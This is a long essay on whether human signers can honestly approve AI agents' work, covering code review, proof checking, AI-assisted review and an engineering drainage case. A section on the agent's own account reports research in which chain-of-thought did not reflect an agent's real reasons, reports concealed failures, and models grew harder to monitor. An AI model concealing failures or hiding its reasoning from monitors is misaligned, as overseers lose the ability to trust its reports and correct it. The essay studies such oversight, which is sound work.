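Human review declined across this whole company as volume grew, and the decline wasn't concentrated in AI-written code. In comparisons of work by the same author in the same month, AI-authored pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge.

Public projects also show less review where volume is higher. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very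 productive people caused it. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%, so agents probably worsened an existing habit of skipping review.

Whether a change gets reviewed does not seem to depend on how well the contributor knows the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Low-ownership contributors may have been submitting simpler changes, but they are also the least able to spot the agent's mistakes.

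### Rules for signing AI-written code

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, have kept a signature rule and adapted it to AI. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding that line and requires the human who submits the code to review all of it, add their own line and take full responsibility. An AI assistant may not send a bug report or a fix by itself, and it must state anything it could not test.

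The rule came out of a meeting of Linux kernel maintainers in late 2025, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The rule also calls for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag when AI helped. Sasha Levin, the developer who proposed writing the policy down, did not commit to enforcing it.

The sign-off line was originally a statement about copyright and licensing, which a person can truthfully make about code they have barely read. The new duty to review requires much more, but the line, like an engineer's seal, doesn't prove that the signer did the review. Kernel maintainers have some protection because they can reject a contribution and stop trusting whoever sent it. This takes time, and according to the documentation, they already waste too much of it on unverified reports and untested fixes.

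Amazon holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, and puts less weight on approvals. It also limits each agent's permissions and prohibits some destructive actions. The Next Web reports that IBM has also argued for human accountability throughout AI development, and warned that putting "humans in the loop" can amount to "liability laundering". Unlike Amazon's rule, the kernel's gives outsiders a named person who claims to have read the code, but that claim is useful only if submitters have enough time to read it.

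### What rubber-stamping needs

The failures share some conditions, though not all of them share every one.

| | Foreclosures | Cigna | Court filings | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the volume | Servicers | The insurer | The lawyers | The company |
| Immediate cost of approving | None | None | None | None |
| Record of what the signer examined | No log by the signer | Time per claim, held internally | None needed to file | Comments, if any |
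| Who found the problem | Borrowers' lawyers | Reporters | Opposing lawyers and judges | Researchers, who found less review but no rise in reversals |

In every case, approving was the easiest choice at the time, because examining the item took effort and refusing it meant delay. The harm from a bad approval fell on somebody else, usually much later. If Stephan had spent ten minutes on each affidavit, he would have finished 48 in a day and started the next morning with 352 left over. GMAC could then have hired more signers or replaced him with a faster one.

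Whether to blame the signer or the workload depends on whether a competent person could have done the examination in the time available. At GMAC and Cigna, nobody could have, so the companies are mainly responsible, although the signers could still have refused to swear to things they did not know. LoDuca had time to look up the cases and did not, so more time would not have helped. The software company is an intermediate case. Its reviewers could have read any one change properly, but probably not all of them, and the target counted only merged pull requests. Fining individual reviewers would not have given them more time.

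Agents could make the missing record easier to supply, because software can log how long an approval took and which files the reviewer opened. An employer who wanted to know whether reviewers were reading the files could tell from an average like the 1.2 seconds in Cigna's own figures that they were not. A longer average would prove less, since a reviewer who learned about the log could leave a file open and do something else.

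### When a quick approval is right

Many quick approvals are sensible. A request to list the files in a folder, for example, doesn't need a minute's thought. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user spends ten seconds on each prompt and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. The user would then spend about 20 hours for each dangerous command caught. An automatic check or a restriction on what the agent can do would be a better safeguard, and the user could spend those hours reviewing plans, which people seem readier to object to. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

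This defence works only if mistakes are both small and reversible in practice. Cigna could say that it was denying claims for cheap tests and that patients could appeal, but it expected about 95% of patients not to. A developer can undo a code change in minutes if someone notices the fault before it corrupts customers' data. In the foreclosures, a mistake could lead to a borrower losing their home.

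A quick approval is also dishonest if the signer claims to have examined work they did not examine. The servicers could defend most of their foreclosures on the facts, but their employees had still sworn to knowledge they did not have. A company that lets low-risk code through on automated checks alone should say so in its records and not add a reviewer's name.

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to approve 100 changes, which is six minutes each. If automated checks approve 80 low-risk changes, the reviewer can spend half an hour on each of the other 20 and truthfully sign for those. But whoever sorts the changes will sometimes classify a dangerous one as low-risk, and no person will read it. Reading four of the 80 at random each week would help to show how often that happens, but the employer would have to provide another two hours for it.

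## Can the signer understand the work, and does the signer improve it?

Extra review time helps only if reviewers can understand the work, and the four views disagree about how much they must understand. On the strict view, the signer must understand every engineering decision well enough to have made it. Under graded supervision, the signer must understand enough to step in. People who would set terms in advance mainly require the signer to understand the problem and its risks. Sceptics such as Green doubt that one person can understand enough to be the main safeguard. Part of the disagreement is over the word "understand", which covers at least four different abilities.

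### Four kinds of understanding

A signer may be able to redo the work, follow it, check it, or explain and defend its decisions, and can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose an agent reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, without knowing how the agent found the factors. If the number had hundreds of digits, a computer could still multiply the factors easily, but finding them could be practically impossible. A signer might also follow a calculation line by line and never notice that it answers the wrong question. A chief engineer may be able to defend choosing an arch over a beam but not be able to run the analysis software.

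The professions' rules ask for different abilities.

| The signer can | Which means | Rules that ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the work | Reach the result independently | North Carolina's guideline on AI; NCEES's rule for successor engineers, who must actually redo it |
| Follow it | Trace how the inputs led to the result | Engineers and Geoscientists BC's advisory, where a project involves safety or environmental risks |
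| Check it | Find out whether the result is right | Medicare's rule that a radiologist must look at the images as well as the resident's report |
| Explain and defend it | Give reasons for the decisions and answer questions about them | Florida's test of responsible charge; the Federation of State Medical Boards' advice on AI |

A client needs a correct result and someone who understands it. If the town wants to hang a water main from its footbridge in ten years, somebody will have to know why the beams are as deep as they are and what would overload them. A signer who had only checked the design could say it was sound when they signed it, but might not know how much it could safely be changed. The ability to redo the work matters less to the client, because it protects nobody unless the signer uses it.

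### What a proof checker leaves to a person

Mathematics best shows how far checking can go without the other abilities. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI writes the statement of a theorem and its proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to follow the argument to know it is valid. But somebody still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they meant to prove.

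The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A short, natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it could pass. It is more dangerous for the statement to cover too little. If the code covered only whole exponents greater than 3 and less than 4, there would be nothing to prove, and Lean would accept a trivial proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

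On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems have code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. But a signer who assumed that the Lean code verified the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

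Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that many were still unconfirmed, though it gave no reason to expect failures.

The confirmation can take minutes or weeks. One of the release's most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which experts have checked, so a specialist could read it in minutes. The company Axiom formalised a famously long theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Reading them at one line a minute would take more than two working weeks, and Xena's author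 had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would tend to make the theorem false.

Several Lean experts worry about a rush to formalise everything. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

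Papers without Lean code had no such protection. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

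### Work that has no proof checker

A footbridge has no formal statement that a person could read and confirm. Software can check a design against a building code's rules, but not whether the design is based on the right loads and site data. Mathematicians at least have the original problem in writing, whereas the town may never have written down that it sends a gritting vehicle over the bridge in winter.

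Omissions are a particular problem in reports and drawings, which have no equivalent of the Lean checker that rejects a proof with a gap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. The test did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would have scored well.

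A signer can still learn a good deal from imperfect checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses how a person can verify a model's answer without seeing inside the model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a check done properly passes a faulty design 20% of the time, and the engineer does the check wrongly 10% of the time, which always lets the fault through. A single check then misses the fault 28% of the time, while three independent checks would all miss it only about 2% of the time.

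The checks have to be independent for this to work. Balancing the forces on three beams doesn't count as three independent checks, because a wrong load would pass all three. It would be more useful to check one beam, look up the load in the building code and ask the town what vehicles it owns.

### What the agent's own account is worth

A signer who cannot follow the work directly may turn to the agent's account of it. The action log is the most dependable part if ordinary software keeps it, because it then records which files the agent opened and changed, regardless of what the agent reports. The log does not show why the agent acted, so people read its final report or its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which the chain of thought did not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and other research in which reports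 concealed failures.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described reading a model's reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour, and one that future development could destroy. On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

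One of these properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, 2026). The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Engineering decisions differ from competition mathematics, but many important design choices, such as filling in a missing load, take a person much less than 40 minutes, so an agent might make them without writing anything down.

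A signer can defend a decision without knowing how the agent reached it, because the reasons for a decision are different from the process that produced it. A doctor defends a choice of antibiotic by citing the patient's test results and the treatment guidelines, and nobody asks how the idea first came to mind. An engineer can defend the depth of a beam in the same way, from the loads and the building code, as long as the justification holds up independently of the agent.

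Hidden reasoning does more harm when the agent noticed something and didn't record it. If the agent rejected a different foundation because one soil sample looked odd, the signer would want to know about the sample. The signer can require the agent to list the options it rejected and every value it assumed, but that list is also the agent's own account and could leave something out. The signer could find assumed values, even unlisted ones, by comparing the values in the design with the original site data.

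### Reviewing with another AI's help

Companies increasingly use AI to help people review AI output. Google DeepMind tested this with fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with access to a search engine correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time. People working without it were right 75.1% of the time on average, or 80.6% when several people voted on each sentence.

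The people were still useful when the researchers sent them only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using people for these sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. That is about 69 fewer errors than the AI made alone, a reduction of nearly 30%.

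Showing people the evidence helped because it left the judgment to them. When they also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As people became better at the task, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm. An employer who tests a review tool on new staff would therefore have to test it again a few months later.

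Such review also takes a lot of time. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, and people completed about 25 ratings an hour, so the unaided ratings for the 280 sentences took about 61 hours. They removed about 30 errors, or one every two hours. That could be worthwhile for a connection in a bridge but not for a line in an internal memo. The method worked partly because this AI, unlike GPT-5-mini in the tests by Xu and colleagues, was fairly good at identifying its own doubtful answers.

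A debate between two AIs can also help a reviewer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most of the public. They designed the experiments so that about half of these people began with a mistaken belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy did not improve when one copy argued for a single answer and people could question it.

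The single advocate is worryingly similar to an agent reporting on its own work. A firm could give its reviewers an opposing case by asking a second model to argue that a design is unsafe. It should not expect too much from this, because 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The participants were not experts, and an engineer might judge the arguments better. But nobody in these experiments had to find a fault that neither side had mentioned.

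Some firms have one AI check another, with no human reviewer. Like a person, an AI reviewer can be swayed by an agent's good record. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model checked figures that another AI had extracted from company accounts. When told that only 3% of drafts contained an error, the model looked up far fewer figures and missed more errors. Checking less was partly sensible, because under the costs in its instructions, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. But also telling the model to treat claims about the record as unverified did not restore the checking. A firm could instead withhold the agent's record from the reviewing model.

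### Whether the helper makes the same mistakes

A second AI is most useful if it fails on different things from the first. Suppose an agent produces ten faulty designs in every 100, and a reviewing model misses 20% of faults in general. If its misses are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, two of the ten faulty designs pass review. If the two models tend to overlook the same faults, the reviewer might miss 70% of this agent's faults, and seven would pass. Testing the reviewer on faults that people invented could fail to reveal this difference.

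Evidence suggests that models share many blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between models that were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, a better reviewing model may catch more errors overall but fewer of those a better agent still makes.

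But the overlap is far from complete when AI systems look for faults. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 22 more errors than the best one alone. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. The scientists judged 81.8% of the points that only the AIs raised to be correct. A firm that already uses one AI reviewer would therefore probably gain more variety by adding a competent person than by adding a second AI.

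### Whether the human makes the result better

A person who notices different things from the AI can still make the result worse by overruling it when it was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but clear loss. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also tended to do worse than the better of the two in tasks that involved choosing between options, as most approvals do.

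Those experiments predate capable agents, but a later trial with a language model had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Jain and colleagues did get a better result from combining people and AI than from the AI alone, by giving people only the questions on which people were stronger.

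AI's lead in diagnosis has since become very large on some tests. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering medical tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study did not test doctors reviewing the AI's diagnoses, so it cannot show whether a reviewer would have helped.

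A rough calculation shows how good a reviewer would need to be. In 100 of the hardest cases, the system would be right in 83 and wrong in 17. A doctor who overruled just 5% of the correct diagnoses would introduce about four errors, and would have to correct about a quarter of the system's 17 errors to be as accurate as the system alone. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same doctor would have to correct nearly all of its errors. At 98%, even correcting every error would not make up for the ones the doctor introduced.

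| Correct diagnoses by the AI, out of 100 | Lost if the reviewer overrules 5% of them | Wrong diagnoses to correct | Share the reviewer must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 4.2 | 17 | 24% |
| 95 | 4.8 | 5 | 95% |
| 98 | 4.9 | 2 | Impossible |

The calculation is less favorable for doctors choosing a diagnosis than for engineers reviewing a design. An engineer who doubts a sound connection usually asks for another calculation, which takes an hour but doesn't change the connection. A doctor can likewise order another test or ask a colleague. A reviewer who questions a result without replacing it can raise more false alarms and still do some good, as long as somebody has time to deal with them.

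### Skill that fades with disuse

A signer who understands the work today may understand it less well after a few years of approving an agent's work. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* warns that oversight by someone who can no longer do the work "becomes a signature". Mitchell and colleagues also expect overseers' skills to fade, and add that people who use agents from the start of their careers may never acquire those skills.

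The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres then did examinations with or without the AI, depending on the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

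Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

The study was observational, though, and something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths even if they had lost no skill. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less watchful on days without the AI, which would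 be easier to reverse. The study also does not show that patients were worse off overall, since trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas while using such systems.

Either explanation would be a problem for a signer, who has to look for what the agent did not mark. The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. An engineering firm could have each signer design one connection in 50 unaided and then compare the result with the agent's version. For a signer who reviews 50 connections a week, this might take an hour or two, and the comparison would also independently check the agent's work.

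### What a less accurate signer can add

If only accuracy mattered, the evidence would often favour letting the agent decide alone. Where an agent is clearly better than the available reviewers, routine human approval may add errors as well as cost. Regulators already let a few narrow medical tools act without human approval.

But these accuracy tests use questions that somebody has already framed and answered, and much of a professional's work is deciding what the question is. A council member may mention at a meeting that crowds gather on the old bridge to watch the fireworks, which changes the load the new bridge has to carry. An agent can allow for this only if somebody tells it. An engineer who hears the remark has an advantage even if the agent is better at calculation, though that advantage may shrink as firms connect agents to more of their meetings and records.

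Other decisions have no correct answer to score against. A more expensive bridge may last 20 years longer, and a treatment that prolongs life may make it less pleasant. An agent can estimate the consequences, perhaps better than anyone, but the choice belongs to the town or the patient. The signer has to notice when the agent has made such a choice for them, and let them decide instead.

A signer can also refuse to sign without finding an error. An engineer who cannot tell where the soil data came from has enough reason to withhold the seal, even if the agent's design later proves sound.

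Finally, a person or an organization has to answer for the result. In August 2026, when critics objected to an earlier set of AI-written mathematical results, OpenAI told Scientific American, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results" (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). A company can reasonably promise this when Lean has checked the proof and an expert has confirmed its statement, even if none of the company's staff can follow the argument.

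The promise is worth less for a bridge, because no program can confirm that the town asked for the right bridge. Somebody has to be able to explain the choices that software did not check. Before each seal, a firm could have a colleague ask the signer to explain, without consulting the agent's report, the reasons for the main decisions and what would have changed them. If the signer can't answer, the design isn't ready to seal, however accurate the agent has been.

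## A worked case: signing for a week of agents' design work

Suppose the town that ordered the footbridge also needs drainage for a new road and the houses along it. In one week, AI agents produce a design with 400 calculations and 60 drawing sheets. One licensed engineer has 40 hours that week to direct the work, review it and decide whether to seal it. The figures are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

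The calculations give the flow in each pipe, the pipe's width and slope, and the size of a basin that holds back storm water before it reaches a stream. Checking them takes 40 hours at 6 minutes each, and checking the sheets takes another 30 hours at 30 minutes each, so a full review takes 70 hours. In 40 hours, the engineer could check every calculation but no sheets, or every sheet and a quarter of the calculations.

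Skipping the sheets would be risky. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on drawings of bridges and tunnels. The best scores were above 90% for reading drawings and for redrawing a single printed page, but when the models had to adapt a sheet to new dimensions, the best got only 48% of the changed values right. Some faults don't show in print. A drawing file keeps different kinds of item, such as outlines and dimensions, on separate layers, and a sheet can print perfectly even when items are on the wrong layers. The next engineer to edit that file could then change or hide the wrong items.

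### The arithmetic of sampling

The engineer has too little time to check everything and might check calculations at random. Suppose four of the 400 are wrong. A random check of 211, which takes about 21 hours, has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It misses all four only if they are among the 189 the engineer leaves out, and the chance of that is (189 × 188 × 187 × 186) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397), or 4.9%.

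The engineer also has to notice the error. Participants in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed about half the silent defects at their best. If the engineer spots each error half the time, the chance of finding at least one in the sample falls from 95% to 71%. Checking all 400 raises it to about 94%, because the chance of missing all four is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6.25%. Even then, the engineer misses two of the four errors on average and has only a 6.25% chance of finding all four.

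False alarms take time too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An engineer with the same false-alarm rate would query about 40 of the 396 correct calculations. At 15 minutes each, those queries would add ten hours to the 70-hour estimate.

Factories sample a batch of goods mainly to decide whether the whole batch is likely to be acceptable. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that the US military used sampling for bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. An inspector who finds too many duds rejects the whole batch, but sampling does not repair the untested bullets. If the engineer checks a sample of 211 calculations, corrects any errors found there and seals the design, nearly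 three of the four errors remain on average.

A better response to an error is to send the batch back and find the cause, because agents running the same model may have repeated the error. If they used the wrong pipe roughness in 40 calculations, a random check of 28 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and would take less than three hours. Once the engineer knew what to look for, software could search the rest. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch repeated errors than isolated ones.

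Checks can still miss an error in all 400 calculations if it lies in a shared assumption. Engineers often estimate peak flow by multiplying the area, the rainfall intensity and the share of the rain that runs off. For two hectares of mostly paved ground, with 90% runoff and 60 millimetres of rain an hour, the flow is 0.30 cubic metres a second. If the system should be able to handle 80 millimetres an hour, the correct flow is 0.40, and the town would get pipes that are too small even though the arithmetic was right.

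### The engineer's week under each standard

How the engineer spends the week depends on which standard they follow. The standard in engineering is to be involved throughout the work, and the standard in medicine is to be present for the critical portions. A third option is to set terms in advance and inspect the work afterwards.

| | Involvement throughout | Presence at critical portions | Terms, then inspection |
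|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Makes the main design decisions (8 h) | Chooses four critical portions (4 h); works through one with an agent (4 h) | Writes the terms (8 h) |
| Tuesday | Settles new decisions (1 h); reviews (7 h) | Works through two more portions (8 h) | Tries the terms on one street and revises them (8 h) |
| Wednesday | Settles new decisions (1 h); reviews (7 h) | Works through the last portion (4 h); checks critical work (4 h) | Answers agents' questions (4 h); inspects (4 h) |
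| Thursday | Settles new decisions (1 h); reviews (7 h) | Checks critical work (8 h) | Inspects (8 h) |
| Friday | Settles new decisions (1 h); reviews (5 h); completes records (2 h) | Samples routine work (6 h); completes records (2 h) | Inspects (6 h); completes records (2 h) |
| Calculations checked | 150 | 94 | 80 |
| Sheets checked | 22 | 17 | 20 |

The engineer stays involved throughout the week. On Monday, the engineer decides what storm the system must handle, how much water may enter the stream, which pipe materials to allow and where to put the basin. After that, the agents refer to the engineer any new decision that affects safety. The engineer can handle these remotely, since the Florida Administrative Code allows an engineer to be available within a reasonable time by email or video call.

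By Friday, the engineer has checked 150 calculations and 22 sheets, and can seal them if they form a complete part of the system. For that part, the engineer has directed, reviewed and understood the work, and had the power to change it and enough time to check it. Checking the rest will take another 44 hours, so the engineer will finish on the Monday of the third week.

The engineer chooses four portions of the design as critical: the runoff estimate, the basin, the outlet to the stream, and the low point where a blockage would flood houses. Together they contain 60 calculations and 12 sheets. The engineer works through the decisions in these portions with an agent, checks every calculation and sheet, and then samples a tenth of the routine work.

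Medicare limits an anaesthesiologist to directing four anaesthetics at a time, and the Code of Federal Regulations also bars other work that would interfere with directing them. If the engineer followed the same rules, they would run no more than four agents and keep the week free of other projects. Four may be the wrong number for agents, because they can wait at a critical portion until the engineer is free.

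*MarkovSim* (2026) offers some support for concentrating on a few decisions. Its agent built engineering simulations and stopped about seven times per run for a stand-in engineer to review its work. The reviewer approved the work at 79.9% of these stops. All 27 corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load, rather than how the agent had used the software. But these corrections cover only the mistakes the reviewer noticed. Agents also make plain calculation errors, such as a miscount of the reinforcing bars in *Human-Enhanced Loop Modeling (HELM)* (2026), which used agents to model concrete bridge barriers.

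With this schedule, the engineer can answer the questions about direction and understanding for the critical portions and can still stop any part of the design, but can only partly answer the question about review. The 40 hours are enough only because the engineer leaves most of the routine work unread. If the four errors fall at random, about 3.5 of them remain on average, though mostly where they would do less harm. Harold Dodge, who helped popularise acceptance sampling, supported a similar trade-off in 1942. NIST quotes him as saying that inspection should increase with the importance of what is inspected and decrease as the record of quality improves.

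On Monday, the engineer sets the terms of the work by writing down the design storm, the permitted flow into the stream and the allowed materials. The terms might also draw on Florida's Turnpike's *Drainage Design Checklist* (2026), which requires pipes to be steep enough for water to flow at 2.5 feet per second and carry sediment away. It also requires designers to check whether water leaves the system fast enough to need erosion control. Software can test every pipe against numerical limits like the one for flow speed. If soil data are missing or a pipe would hit a gas main, the agents must stop and ask.

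British road engineers already agree on terms in advance for larger structures. Under the 2025 version of National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures*, since superseded, the designer, the checker and the approving authority sign the design criteria before the detailed design goes ahead. If the design departs from those criteria, the agreement becomes invalid and the designer must submit a revision. An engineer could treat an agent's departure from its terms the same way.

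These terms provide better answers to the questions about direction and power than to the one about understanding, because review covers only a fifth of the calculations and a third of the sheets. As with the medical schedule, there is enough time only if partial review is acceptable.

### Whether partial review is enough

An engineer who had followed either of the partial schedules could truthfully state on Friday what they had decided, checked and sampled. A seal on the whole design would imply more than that, and some public authorities explicitly require more. The State of Tennessee's *Quality Manual* (2025), which covers the state's road projects, calls for a formal check of all design calculations, such as those for storm sewers and culverts. It uses spot checks to find out whether people followed the checking procedure, rather than to sample the calculations themselves.

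Under the Tennessee manual, the checker must be a licensed engineer who neither prepared the work nor will seal it, so the engineer in this case could not do that check even with 70 free hours. WSDOT's *Design Quality Management Plan*, a template from Washington State's transportation department, calls for every work product to be "reviewed, checked, and understood" before it leaves the office. FHWA, the federal highway agency, worked with state officials on a framework for finding design errors before plans are final, in response to a recommendation from accident investigators.

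These procedures do not mention agents, but NSPE's ethics board holds that technical work generated by AI needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

### Conditions for an honest signature

Seven conditions follow from the professional standards and the evidence on reviewers. A firm could meet all of them now, at the following cost.

| Condition | In the drainage case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
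| Competence in the field | The engineer could have designed the system without agents | No extra hours, but fewer people can sign |
| Main decisions made or approved early | The engineer sets the storm, discharge, materials and layout, and settles what agents refer | 12 hours |
| A limit on volume | The engineer seals only what they have reviewed | 70 hours of review, so the seal comes more than a week later |
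| Independent checks | A second engineer checks the whole design | 70 hours of that engineer's time |
| Planted errors | A colleague alters 20 calculations | 2 hours to review them, plus the colleague's time |
| Records | Each reviewer logs what they checked and found | 2 hours |
| Power to refuse | The firm accepts a late or incomplete design without penalising the engineer | Delay whenever the engineer uses it |

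Competence has to come first, because the other conditions give little protection if the engineer cannot recognise a bad design. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors advises engineers not to use AI on a project unless they have already established competence in that kind of work. A structural engineer could not become competent in drainage design by reading the agents' explanations of it.

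The second engineer's check is most useful if it does not start from the agents' figures. National Highways requires the checker to build separate models and analyse the design without seeing the designer's calculation sheets, although the two may compare results. It also requires more independence as the risk rises. The checker may belong to the design team if the structure is simple, but must come from another organisation if it is complex. If each engineer in the drainage case spots half of the errors, and they miss errors independently, one of the four errors remains on average.

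Software can do some of this checking. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that shows the user the dimensions, supports and loads, and starts calculating only after the user confirms them. Its developers tested its calculations against textbook solutions, with a 1% tolerance, or against a separate program, with a 2% to 3% tolerance. A second drainage program could similarly recalculate all 400 results, but someone would have to enter the rainfall and survey data from the original sources, because importing the agents' data would carry over the wrong storm.

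In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a review by the share of planted errors it misses. Suppose the engineer finds ten of the 20 planted errors and three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the design had about six real errors, and about three remain. This estimate is rough because finding ten of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 27% to 73%. A firm could combine results from several projects to narrow the range.

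The result also depends on how subtle the planted errors are. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. To plant errors in drawings, a firm could copy Zheng and colleagues, who tested their scoring software by adding faults such as missing text and changed digits to 232 correct pages.

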